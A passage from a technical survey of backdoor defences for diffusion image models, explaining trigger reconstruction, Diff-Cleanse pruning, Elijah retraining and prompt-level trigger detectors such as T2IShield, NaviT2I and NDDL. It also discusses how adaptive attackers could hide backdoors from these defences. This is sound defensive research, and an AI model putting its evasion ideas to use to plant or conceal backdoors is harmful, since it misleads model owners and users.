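All four methods require control over the starting noise. Their main versions also require white-box access, meaning the defender can read the weights and calculate how the output depends on the input. Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint has both, but a customer of an image-generation website usually has neither. Truong and Le describe a "gray-box" version for defenders who can't read the weights, but it still requires the array from every denoising step and a copy of the model to train. None of the searches requires the original training images.

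A second assumption is that the trigger is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the noise. Every equation above contains a single $r$, and the search adjusts only that array. *BackdoorDM*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks and defences for diffusion models, lists BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as the main targets of both Elijah and TERD, and all three attacks use this kind of trigger.

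*BackdoorDM* describes Elijah as searching for a trigger that maintains its shift throughout the run, so the search would have no stable pattern to find if the trigger changed from one input to the next. *BadRSSD* (2026) reports that TERD fails against a newer attack whose triggers act like small, unstructured changes spread over the whole input.

The pattern must also be strong enough to stand out. Mo and colleagues weakened the triggers and found that TERD's detection became less reliable once a TrojDiff trigger had a tenth of its original strength. At that strength, the attack also visibly damaged the model's ordinary images, because the network could no longer separate triggered noise from clean noise. With these attacks, a careful user might therefore notice the damage caused by making the trigger faint.

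Elijah and Diff-Cleanse also assume that the triggered images vary little. This holds easily for a single picture but only loosely for a class of images, such as varied pictures of horses, and for such targets Jiang and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. A defender with an unknown model can't tell in advance which threshold applies. Trying both raises the risk of false alarms, because a clean model's images pass as similar more easily at the lower threshold. The perfect accuracy on class targets doesn't show how many false alarms a defender would get by trying both on every downloaded model.

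## Pruning the channels that respond to the trigger

Instead of deleting a backdoored model, its owner can use a reconstructed trigger to find the parts of the network that react to it and remove only those. Defenders of image classifiers often do this, on the premise that specific components of the network are responsible for the backdoor, as *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes. Jiang and colleagues applied the same premise to diffusion models in the second stage of Diff-Cleanse.

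Each layer of the U-Net turns its input into a stack of maps, and a separate group of weights computes each map. A channel is one map together with its weights. Diff-Cleanse estimates how much each channel matters on clean inputs and on triggered ones, deletes the channels where the two estimates differ most, and briefly retrains the rest.

### Building the triggered inputs

The program starts with a batch of 16 clean images and adds noise to them in the usual way. For the triggered version it also adds the reconstructed pattern $\hat r$:

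$$x_t^b = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + \rho_t\,\hat r$$

Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's schedule for $\rho_t$, Jiang and colleagues increase $\rho_t$ linearly from 0.0002 at the first step to 1 at the last. The defender may not know the exact target either, so they use an ordinary image as $x_0$.

Both guesses would be inaccurate midway through the process. At step 500 of 1,000 in the standard DDPM schedule, the straight line gives 0.50, while the true factor is 0.72 for BadDiffusion and 0.96 for TrojDiff. By step 950, the line gives 0.95, close to the true factors of 0.99 and 1.00. The image's weight has also dropped to about 0.01 by then, so the choice of image hardly matters. Diff-Cleanse scores channels only on steps after 950, where these inputs closely resemble the attacker's.

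### Scoring a channel

The program computes the usual noise-prediction loss, $L_t = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, for both clean and triggered inputs. The next step is to find how much this loss would change without a given channel. Measuring that directly would require deleting each channel in turn and computing the loss again.

A Taylor expansion gives an estimate for all of them at once. The gradient $g$ of a weight $w$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss changes by roughly $-wg$. The estimate is exact only for tiny changes, but one backward pass through the network yields the gradients of all the weights. The importance of channel $i$, with weights $\theta_{i1}, \theta_{i2}, \dots$, is then

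$$I_i = \sum_k \Big|\,\theta_{ik} \sum_{t > 950} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta_{ik}}\Big|.$$

Diff-Cleanse computes this score once on clean inputs and once on triggered ones, and subtracts the clean score from the triggered one.

Suppose a layer has four channels with two weights each, and the program has already added up the gradients over the scored steps.

| Channel | Weights | Gradients, clean | Gradients, triggered | Clean score | Triggered score | Difference |
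|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.05 | 1.0, −1.0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Channel 2 has a triggered score of |0.6 × 1.0| + |0.4 × (−1.0)| = 1.00 and a clean score of 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. Diff-Cleanse deletes this channel because it has the largest difference between the two scores. Channel 3 has the highest triggered score, but deleting it would also damage ordinary images, which is why Diff-Cleanse subtracts the clean score. In a real layer of 256 channels, Diff-Cleanse would delete about three to five.

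The score comes from *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2023), which presents Diff-Pruning, a method for making models smaller and faster. Diff-Pruning deletes the channels that matter least on clean inputs, so in the example it would start with channel 4 and leave the backdoor in place.

The standard formula adds the products and then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Fang and colleagues prevent this by adding up absolute values, because a sampler runs the network many times and small disturbances can grow along the way. In the example, cancellation would reduce channel 2's triggered score to 0.20 and its difference to 0.15, and the program would delete channel 3 instead.

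### Why only the noisiest steps count

In the last 50 steps of the noising process, the input is almost pure noise. A network can predict the noise in a clean input by nearly copying the input, so the clean loss is close to zero. On a triggered input, any part of the trigger that a backdoored network includes in its estimate adds to the loss. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that the loss on triggered inputs is largest at late steps, while the loss on clean inputs is largest at early ones.

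Fang and colleagues, who prune for compression, make the opposite choice and leave out the noisiest steps. They argue that when the loss is close to its minimum, its gradients are mostly noise and give a poor estimate of a channel's importance. In one CIFAR-10 model, the clean loss had fallen to 5% of its maximum by step 250.

Their argument exposes a weakness in Diff-Cleanse, which takes its clean scores from the steps where they are least reliable and ignores the early steps, where the network adds fine detail. Subtracting the clean score may therefore protect ordinary image quality less well than the formula suggests. Jiang and colleagues varied the starting step on models from all three attacks and removed the backdoor every time. They chose 950 mainly because it saves computation.

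### Deleting channels instead of zeroing weights

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the shape of the network unchanged. Structural pruning removes whole channels, along with the weights in the next layer that multiply their outputs. According to Jiang and colleagues, unstructured pruning often fails because the backdoor tends to return during fine-tuning.

In a BadDiffusion model whose trigger is a stop sign, setting the trigger-sensitive channels to zero altered the backdoor without removing it, and the target even began to appear in images generated from clean noise. A likely reason is that zeroed weights remain in the network, so further training can move them away from zero. Deleting a channel removes its weights, so they can't be retrained.

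This single example is weak evidence for removing channels instead of scattered weights, because here too the program acted on whole channels. It does support deleting channels rather than zeroing them, though a program that kept the zeros fixed during fine-tuning might work just as well.

Diff-Cleanse removes the same small share of channels from every layer, whereas earlier defences for classifiers mostly prune the deep layers. When Jiang and colleagues tried pruning mainly the deep layers of diffusion models, the best share of channels to remove varied widely between attacks.

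### Fine-tuning with the backdoored model as a reference

Pruning damages ordinary images, so the program fine-tunes the smaller network $\theta'$ on clean inputs. The loss has two parts:

$$L = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, t)\|^2 + \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t)\|^2$$

The first is the ordinary training loss. The second keeps the pruned network's estimates close to those of the original network $\theta$, which still contains the backdoor.

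The backdoored model can serve as a reference because the program queries it only on inputs without a trigger. On such inputs the attacker made it behave like a clean model, and it learned that behaviour from far more data than the defender has. Its outputs therefore reflect the skill the defender wants to recover and, in principle, nothing about how to respond to the trigger. In tests on a subset of the models, the second term reduced the rise in FID by 28% to 44% and did not change the fall in ASR.

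The training images can come from the suspect model too. Jiang and colleagues generated them from clean noise, used 3,000 to 6,000 per model, and trained for 40 epochs, or passes through the set. Synthetic and real images gave about the same results on the two models where they compared them. For CIFAR-10 models, scoring and pruning took about a minute and fine-tuning about 40 minutes on one GPU, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train such a model from scratch.

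This loss does not penalise responses to the trigger, so fine-tuning has no term that would remove any part of the backdoor that pruning misses.

### What the repair costs

Jiang and colleagues compared Diff-Cleanse with ordinary Diff-Pruning because no other trigger-guided pruning method existed. For each method, they chose the smallest share of channels whose removal eliminated the backdoor. Diff-Cleanse had to remove 1% to 2% of channels, while Diff-Pruning had to remove 7% to 13% in most cases and 5% for latent diffusion models. Removing only 2% with Diff-Pruning left both the backdoor and the image quality largely intact.

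| Attack and model | FID rise, Diff-Pruning | FID rise, Diff-Cleanse | ASR fall, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 8.37 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ faces | 8.03 | 3.14 | 1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 4.38 | 2.76 | 0.96 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CelebA-HQ faces | 6.82 | 3.99 | 0.93 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | 7.89 | 3.62 | 0.94 |
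| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ faces | 6.45 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| TrojDiff, DDPM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 6.44 | 4.05 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, DDIM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 8.49 | 2.84 | 0.91 |
| TrojDiff, DDPM sampler, CelebA faces | 5.51 | 3.16 | 0.89 |
| TrojDiff, DDIM sampler, CelebA faces | 7.02 | 3.95 | 0.78 |

The last column shows how far the ASR fell, which is only meaningful relative to the starting ASR. A drop of 0.78 is a complete repair if the attack originally worked 78% of the time, but it leaves a dangerous model if the attack worked 98% of the time. Jiang and colleagues state that both methods fully removed the backdoors, which implies that the smaller drops belong to attacks with a lower starting ASR.

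The way ASR was measured makes this plausible for TrojDiff. When the target was a class of CelebA faces, the classifier used to measure ASR was right only about 80% of the time, so even a perfect backdoor would probably score below 1.00. An ASR of zero is also the wrong goal for some class targets. Horses, for example, make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a clean model trained on it should produce a horse in about one image out of ten.

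Both methods lowered ASR equally, so their image quality can be compared fairly. Diff-Cleanse raised FID less in every row, probably because, as in the four-channel example, Diff-Pruning has to prune many harmless channels before it reaches those that carry the backdoor.

An owner repairing a downloaded model would find it harder to choose what share of the channels to prune. The researchers could measure the attack success rate with the attacker's real trigger, but an owner can test only with the reconstructed one. If the reconstructed trigger stops working before the real one does, the owner will prune too little.

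### Weak reconstructions still find the right channels

Jiang and colleagues also pruned models using reconstructed triggers of varying strength. They measured a trigger's strength by the share of similar images it produced, and tested the repaired models with the real trigger. Pruning with even the weak reconstructions brought the ASR close to zero.

This makes sense because ranking channels for pruning is easier than producing the target, which requires a pattern to steer the whole run from the first step to the last. For the ranking, the pattern only has to disturb the network's estimate through the same channels as the real trigger, and the program prunes only the top 1% or 2%.

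Diff-Cleanse prunes a model only after its detector reports a backdoor. The detector may miss the backdoor when the reconstructed trigger is weak, even if that reconstruction would be good enough to guide the repair. An owner who suspects a backdoor for other reasons could prune anyway, though FID would worsen by a few points.

If the search has settled on an accidental, natural trigger rather than a weak version of the attacker's, the high-scoring channels may have little to do with the attacker's backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested Diff-Cleanse's pruning on the difficult triggers that Truong and Le used against Elijah and TERD.

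### Retraining without pruning

Elijah, the older method, keeps every channel and trains the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger. An and colleagues make a frozen copy of the backdoored model, $\epsilon_f$, and update the original to minimize two terms at the first denoising step:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon + \hat r, T) - \epsilon_f(\epsilon, T)\| \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon, T) - \epsilon_f(\epsilon, T)\|$$

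The first term trains the network to respond to triggered noise as the frozen copy responds to the same noise without the trigger. The second term keeps the network's response to clean noise unchanged. Without the frozen copy, the network could satisfy the first term by changing its clean behaviour to match the backdoor.

These two terms disable the real trigger within 20 updates, but when An and colleagues ran their search again on the resulting model, they found another pattern that produced the target. Training for longer might disable such patterns too, but it risks damaging ordinary images. They therefore added the ordinary training loss on clean data, which worked equally well with 10% of the original training set or with images generated by the model itself. Fine-tuning on clean data with the ordinary loss alone left the ASR near 100%, while the full method brought it to zero within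 five epochs.

Across An and colleagues' models, the ASR fell by 0.99 on average and the FID rose by 0.03. They call the FID figure a relative change, so it probably means 3%, whereas the Diff-Cleanse figures appear to be in FID points. The two groups also used different models and numbers of images to compute FID. Even so, Elijah's repair seems to reduce image quality less than Diff-Cleanse does, perhaps because it deletes nothing.

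The drawback of Elijah's retraining should be that it depends more on the reconstruction than pruning does. If $\hat r$ doesn't activate the backdoor, training the network to ignore $\hat r$ ought to achieve little. The evidence is inconsistent. An and colleagues report complete removal for VillanDiffusion with fast samplers, but Jiang and colleagues found that the triggers Elijah reconstructs for such models almost never produce the target. Either the two groups' models differed in some important way, or Elijah's retraining also works with weak triggers.

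A defender could put a trigger found by Diff-Cleanse's search into Elijah's loss and compare the result with pruning. This would test more directly whether deleting channels adds anything. Jiang and colleagues compared Elijah's search with their own but did not compare the removal methods. The *BackdoorDM* benchmark doesn't make this comparison either, since its four defences include Elijah but no form of pruning.

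### Backdoors that share channels with normal function

An attacker who knows about Diff-Cleanse could try to make clean and triggered inputs look alike inside the network. Jiang and colleagues simulated this by adding a term to the attacker's training loss:

$$L' = L + \lambda\,\|\Delta a_t\|^2,$$

where $\Delta a_t$ is the difference between the model's outputs on clean and triggered inputs at the same step. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, image quality kept getting worse during training, and they abandoned that setting. With $\lambda$ at 0.001 and 0.01 the backdoor took hold, but Diff-Cleanse detected it and reduced the ASR by 1.00. The FID rose by 3.78 and 2.95, compared with 2.24 for the unmodified attack.

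The result is encouraging but narrow, since it covers one trigger and one target. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the underlying attack was BadDiffusion or VillanDiffusion. More importantly, the added term compares the network's final outputs, although the main text says it compares activations. A noise trigger works by changing those outputs, so a strong penalty on the difference conflicts with the backdoor, and a weak one may leave the channels mostly unchanged.

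A more dangerous attacker would leave the outputs unchanged and make the backdoor rely on channels that ordinary images also need. In the four-channel example, channel 2 would disappear and channel 3 would take over its function. The difference in scores would then be small for every channel, and any deletion that broke the backdoor would also damage ordinary images. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons most sensitive to small, deliberately harmful disturbances. When the backdoor and the normal function share neurons, this pruning makes a diffusion model lose much of its clean performance. Diff-Cleanse has a better guide in the reconstructed trigger, but it would help little if no channel belonged mainly to the backdoor.

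### Pruning and text triggers

Diff-Cleanse covers only noise triggers, and no published test of trigger-guided pruning on a text trigger seems to exist.

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* provides the nearest evidence, from a test of simple pruning, without a trigger as a guide, on a backdoored copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time at a pruning ratio of 0.3 and 63% of the time at 0.4. It stopped working at 0.5, but by then the FID had doubled from 23.83 to 47.53. The same paper presents the attack, and the trigger it tests is defined by meaning, which is probably among the harder cases. Still, the result suggests that an owner can't expect to prune away a text backdoor without knowing the trigger and keep a usable model.

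Guided pruning might do better. The Taylor score needs only clean and triggered inputs, which could be prompts. The defender could compare the gradients for "a photo of a beautiful cat" with those for "a photo of a cat" and delete the channels that matter only to the first. It is unknown whether a few channels carry a text backdoor, as they seem to for noise triggers. The defender would also first have to find out that "beautiful cat" is the trigger.

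## Finding the trigger words in a prompt

Trigger localisation usually starts from a triggered prompt, so someone has to type the trigger first. A company that runs a suspect model can screen its users' prompts, most of which will be clean, and search only the suspicious ones for trigger words. The screening has to be fast because it applies to every prompt, but the search can take longer.

T2IShield, from Wang and colleagues, flags prompts by their cross-attention maps, then searches each one for the trigger by repeatedly cutting the prompt in half.

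### Attention maps that look alike

In a clean prompt, the cross-attention maps for "boat" and "lake" differ. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger makes the other tokens' maps resemble its own, which they call the assimilation phenomenon. If "latte" is the trigger, the maps for "boat" and "lake" take on the shape of the map for "latte". They attribute this to the trigger having to suppress the other words to produce the attacker's picture.

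To measure the resemblance, the program averages each token's map over the 50 denoising steps, which gives one map $M^{(i)}$ per token. It then computes how far these maps lie, on average, from their mean $\bar M$:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)} - \bar M\big\|_F$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. T2IShield flags the prompt if $F$ is below 2.5.

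In an example with invented values, an image has four regions and its prompt has three tokens. A clean prompt might produce the maps (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 0). Each map is 3.27 from their mean, so $F$ is 3.27 and T2IShield does not flag the prompt. A triggered prompt might produce (4, 0, 0, 0), (3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1, 0). These maps are closer together, so $F$ is only 0.82 and T2IShield flags the prompt.

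The covariance test keeps more of the maps' structure than a single number, which shows only how much they differ. It flattens each map into a vector and uses principal component analysis to reduce the vector to 20 numbers, keeping the directions in which the data vary most. It then computes the covariance matrix of these vectors across the tokens. Ordinary distances between covariance matrices can mislead, so the program takes each matrix's logarithm before passing it to a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues trained this classifier on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts, and tested both methods on new prompts with different triggers and targets.

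| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Frobenius norm | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

The average F1 is 86.5% for the Frobenius-norm test and 88.9% for the covariance test. The improvement comes entirely from VillanDiffusion, and the covariance test misses more of the Rickrolling triggers. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting VillanDiffusion to its maps, which share a shape, as in Rickrolling, but vary so much in strength that they look more like the maps of a clean prompt.

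On VillanDiffusion, the Frobenius-norm test had a precision of 66.1% at a recall of 95.8%. If the evaluation used equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, the test flagged about 49% of the clean ones. On Rickrolling models, the same threshold flagged about 8%. A threshold that suits one model can therefore produce far too many false alarms on another.

Choosing the threshold is also hard when the attack is unknown, because the defender has no triggered prompts from it to tune or train on. Wang and colleagues chose 2.5 because it gave the best average F1 over the two attacks, and they trained the covariance classifier directly on triggered prompts. When they trained it on VillanDiffusion alone, its F1 on Rickrolling dropped from 90.8% to 79.7%. The Frobenius-norm test still reached 94.7% with its threshold set on VillanDiffusion alone, so the cruder test may be safer against an unknown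 attack.

Both tests add only about 10 milliseconds per prompt because the model already computes the maps while generating the image. T2IShield can judge the prompt only after the image is finished, but a company can still withhold the image.

### Halving the prompt

T2IShield looks for the trigger in each flagged prompt by binary search. The idea is that half a prompt still produces the target if that half contains the trigger.

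The program generates an image from the first half of the prompt and compares it with the image from the full prompt. If their CLIP similarity exceeds 0.85, the program keeps the first half. Otherwise it tests the second half the same way. It repeats this with the half it kept until one token remains. If neither half produces a similar enough image, it reports the prompt as a false alarm.

Suppose a user types "two boats on a lake latte at sunset", where each word is one token and "latte" makes the model draw the attacker's picture.

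| Round | Text given to the model | Image | Match? | Images so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two boats on a | Boats | No | 1 |
| 1 | lake latte at sunset | Attacker's picture | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | lake latte | Attacker's picture | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | lake | A lake | No | 4 |
| 3 | latte | Attacker's picture | Yes | 5 |

The search needs five images in addition to the original. Each of the three rounds takes one image if the trigger is in the first half and two if it is in the second, so an eight-token prompt takes between three and six. Testing every token separately would take eight. The difference grows with prompt length, and a 64-token prompt takes 6 to 12 images instead of 64.

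The search located triggers with an F1 of 86.4% on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. CLIP did better than DINOv2, another image encoder, at all five similarity thresholds tested. Raising the threshold makes matches rarer, so it should increase precision and reduce recall, although Wang and colleagues state the opposite.

On an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, localisation took an average of 39 seconds per prompt, and generating one image took 14 seconds. The average is therefore enough time for fewer than three images, while the example needed five, so either the prompts in the timing test were short or many of the searches stopped early. Wang and colleagues consider the search too slow to run on every prompt, so T2IShield flags suspicious prompts first.

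The search can also correct the mistake of flagging a clean prompt, because removing half of the prompt usually changes the picture. This correction isn't fully reliable. With a clean prompt such as "portrait of an astronaut, sharp and highly detailed", the first half alone might produce nearly the same picture, so the search would continue and could return "astronaut" as the trigger.

### When the trigger is a phrase

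Wang and colleagues set the search to stop at a single token, which doesn't work for a two-word trigger. Suppose a user types "a photo of a beautiful cat on grass" into a model that draws a zebra for "beautiful cat" but gives each word its normal meaning on its own.

The first half, "a photo of a", doesn't match. The second half, "beautiful cat on grass", produces a zebra, so the program keeps it. In the next round, "beautiful cat" also produces a zebra, so the program splits that phrase. "Beautiful" alone produces no zebra and "cat" produces a cat, so neither half matches. After five images, the program reports a false alarm and misses the backdoor.

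Stopping at two tokens would solve this case, but not cases where the phrase spans the middle of the prompt. In "this is a beautiful cat on the grass", the first cut falls between "beautiful" and "cat", and the search ends after two images. Stopping at two tokens would also make the search less exact for single-word triggers. In the earlier example, it would return "lake latte" and treat "lake" as part of the trigger.

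Even a trigger that looks like one word can have this problem. CLIP splits "mignneko", one of the triggers in the T2IShield tests, into the tokens "mign" and "neko". The published algorithm cuts the prompt between tokens, so it could separate the two, whereas cutting between words would keep them together.

### Backdoors that change only part of the image

The phrase example also assumes that the image from "beautiful cat" would stay similar to the original zebra on grass. Without the grass, the similarity could fall below 0.85. The search works best if the trigger determines the whole picture, as it does when the target is one fixed image. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "trigger dominance" and argues that many text backdoors violate it. A BadT2I model may add a small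 patch and generate the rest of the image from the prompt. Removing half the prompt then changes most of the image whether or not the trigger remains.

To test the assumption, they replaced single tokens in triggered prompts and recorded how many of the network's neurons became active. Replacing an ordinary word while the trigger was present had little effect on this number in Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion models, but a clear effect in BadT2I and EvilEdit models, so ordinary words still influenced the image in the latter two.

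UFID, a detector from Guan, Hu and colleagues, in *UFID* (2025), depends on trigger dominance too. It appends random phrases such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer" to a prompt and generates an image from each version. With a clean prompt, the additions change the picture. With a triggered prompt, the pictures should stay alike because the trigger overrides the additions. For a batch of $N$ images with CLIP vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the score is

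$$D = \frac{\sum_{m<n}\cos(z_m, z_n)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Four images form six pairs, so the score reaches its maximum of 6/12, or 0.5, when all four are identical. UFID flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold set using clean prompts.

UFID needs only the prompts and the finished images, so even a customer of an image-generation website could use it. But it can't identify which tokens form the trigger, because every version contains the complete original prompt and the program computes one score for the whole batch. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID performs worse when a backdoor's target images are as varied as clean ones.

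*Fine-Grained Prompt Screening*, by Xu and colleagues (2025), measures how each word in a prompt affects the cross-attention of the words that name objects, rather than judging the image as a whole. It looks for a word that disturbs the meaning of those object words. In a prompt about a dog, for example, it would examine how the other words affect "dog". Because every word gets its own score, the same calculation can flag the prompt and locate the trigger.

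### Masking one token at a time

NaviT2I, the method of Zhai and colleagues, also scores each token separately, but it measures the effect on the whole denoising network. It replaces one token with CLIP's padding token and compares the network's internal activations before and after. Both runs start from the same noise, so any difference comes from the replacement.

This handles phrases better than cutting the prompt in half. Masking either word of "beautiful cat" disables the trigger, so both words should get high scores. Zhai and colleagues argue that this will hold for most phrase triggers, since a stealthy backdoor should respond only when every word of its trigger is present.

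Let $A^{(\ell)}(c)$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ for the prompt $c$, and let $c_k$ be the prompt with token $k$ masked. For each layer, the program takes the average absolute difference between $A^{(\ell)}(c)$ and $A^{(\ell)}(c_k)$. In convolutional layers, which process the image region by region, it first averages each channel over the image. Adding up the layers gives the total change $\delta(c, c_k)$. The token's score is

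$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c, c_k)}{\|T(c) - T(c_k)\|_2},$$

where $T(c)$ is the text encoder's output. The division is necessary because masking an important ordinary word also changes the activations. A word with a large effect on the meaning of the prompt should have a large effect on the network, whereas a trigger's effect should be out of proportion.

To judge the whole prompt, NaviT2I compares the highest token score with the typical one:

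$$S(c) = \frac{\max(V)}{\mathrm{mean}(V')}$$

The list $V'$ leaves out scores at or above the 75th percentile, so that the trigger's own score doesn't raise the average. In "two boats on a lake latte at sunset", the program skips the common words "on", "a" and "at". Suppose the remaining scores are 0.9 for "two", 1.2 for "boats", 1.0 for "lake", 4.8 for "latte" and 1.1 for "sunset". The 75th percentile is 1.2, so $V'$ contains 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and their mean is 1.0. The prompt's score is therefore 4.8. A long trigger in a short prompt could weaken this comparison, because some of its tokens' scores would remain in $V'$ and raise the mean.

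The threshold is the mean score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. Setting it this way requires no triggered prompts, an advantage over T2IShield, but causes many false alarms. If the clean scores are normally distributed, about 11.5% of them exceed the threshold. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested NaviT2I on 15 backdoors and found a similar average false alarm rate of 10.3% on clean prompts.

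NaviT2I needs only the first denoising step because the prompt has most of its influence early, while the array is still almost pure noise. Zhai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the network's noise estimates for two prompts, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the noise decreases. They also switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through a 50-step run. The final image followed the prompt from the early steps, even when the other prompt was used for more steps.

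Masking $K$ tokens takes $K+1$ runs of one step each. For typical image captions, $K$ is about 6, so the method takes about 7 steps, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID, which generates four images. Zhai and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per prompt for NaviT2I, 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID, but T2IShield's time includes generating the image, which a user with a clean prompt wants anyway. For that user, T2IShield adds milliseconds to the wait and NaviT2I adds about a second. NaviT2I saves time mainly when it blocks a prompt before generation starts.

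Zhai and colleagues evaluated their method only as a detector, but the scores $V_k$ also rank the tokens of a flagged prompt. Li and colleagues tested whether these scores can locate the trigger words, as did Liu and Zhang.

### Learning how clean generation evolves

T2IShield and NaviT2I each look for a particular abnormality, so an attacker could evade either one by building a backdoor that doesn't produce it. Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, instead learns how generation normally proceeds and measures how far generation from a new prompt departs from that. Like NaviT2I, it requires clean prompts but no triggered ones.

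The program runs the suspect model on clean prompts and summarises every denoising step in a short vector $r_t$. The vector describes three things:

- the cross-attention maps, including how widely attention spreads over the tokens
- the latent, including how much it changed since the previous step
- the network's noise estimate, including its size and variance

A small neural network then learns to predict the change from $r_t$ to $r_{t+1}$, given the step number. For a new prompt, the prediction error at step $t$ is

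$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\|r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $d$ is the length of the vector. The program averages the errors over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's anomaly score $S(p)$. With a single average over the whole run, a brief disturbance could disappear among many normal steps. The threshold again comes from the mean and standard deviation of clean scores.

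Li and colleagues support this with a bound. If the predictor's error on normal changes is at most $\eta$, and the trigger disturbs a step by $\|\delta_t\|$, then the error on that step is at least $\|\delta_t\| - \eta$. A clean step's error is at most $\eta$, so the triggered step is certain to have a larger error only if the disturbance is more than $2\eta$. A backdoor with a smaller disturbance might still be detectable, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

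To localise the trigger, NDDL replaces each token $w_i$ with words that carry little meaning, such as "a", "the", "some", "with" and "of". If the token is part of the trigger, the anomaly score should fall:

$$C_i = S(p) - \operatorname*{median}_{v}\, S\big(p^{(i \to v)}\big)$$

Here $p^{(i \to v)}$ is the prompt with token $i$ replaced by the word $v$. Suppose a prompt containing "latte" and "boats" has an anomaly score of 9.0. Replacing "latte" with three different words gives scores of 3.1, 2.8 and 3.0, so the median is 3.0 and $C_i$ is 6.0. Replacing "boats" gives 8.7, 9.2 and 8.8, so $C_i$ is 0.2. The program reports every token whose $C_i$ exceeds a threshold, so it can return a whole phrase.

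Li and colleagues use several replacement words because a single word might disturb the prompt or interact with the backdoor. They first try each candidate in clean prompts and keep only those that barely change the anomaly score. The median then limits the influence of any replacement that has an unusual effect in a particular prompt.

In the paper's tests, NDDL recovered complete triggers more often than T2IShield or NaviT2I, by a margin that varied with the kind of trigger. It works less well with only one of its three sources of information. On BadT2I, detection accuracy was 64% with attention alone, 60% with the latent alone and 59% with the noise estimate alone, but 99% with all three.

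NDDL detected BadT2I best in steps 16 to 30 of a 50-step run and worst in steps 1 to 15, whereas NaviT2I uses step 1. These results are compatible because the methods make different comparisons. NaviT2I compares two versions of a prompt starting from the same noise, so it can detect a trigger's effect immediately. NDDL compares one run with a general pattern, and Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger's effect hasn't developed enough in the early steps to stand out.

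Localisation takes a lot of computation because each run has to reach the middle steps. With nine replacement words, an eight-token prompt requires 72 extra runs. If each continues to step 30, that is 2,160 steps, or as much work as generating about 43 images. Using only three replacement words would reduce this to about 14 images, still more than T2IShield's three to six. A defender could reasonably rank the tokens with NaviT2I and run NDDL's replacements only on the highest-ranked ones, though this would miss any trigger word that NaviT2I ranks too low.

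### Scanning the whole vocabulary

Liu and Zhang's TokenScanner searches LoRA adapters for trigger words without needing a triggered prompt. It scores every token in CLIP's vocabulary without generating images, which avoids the main computation in testing each token for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues had judged such testing infeasible. Scanning an adapter that changes only the U-Net took about 0.4 seconds, not counting the time to load the model.

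The method depends on the way training changes the weights. Let $\Delta W$ be an adapter's change to one of the cross-attention matrices. Each training example adds to $\Delta W$ a product of an error signal and the vectors of the words in the caption. If the trigger appears in many captions, its contributions accumulate, and

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)\,\bar h^{\top},$$

where $\bar h$ is the trigger's typical text vector, $\delta_i$ is the error signal from example $i$ and $\eta$ is now the learning rate. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by the vector $h(w)$ of another token gives a large result if $h(w)$ points in a similar direction to $\bar h$. TokenScanner therefore scores each token by

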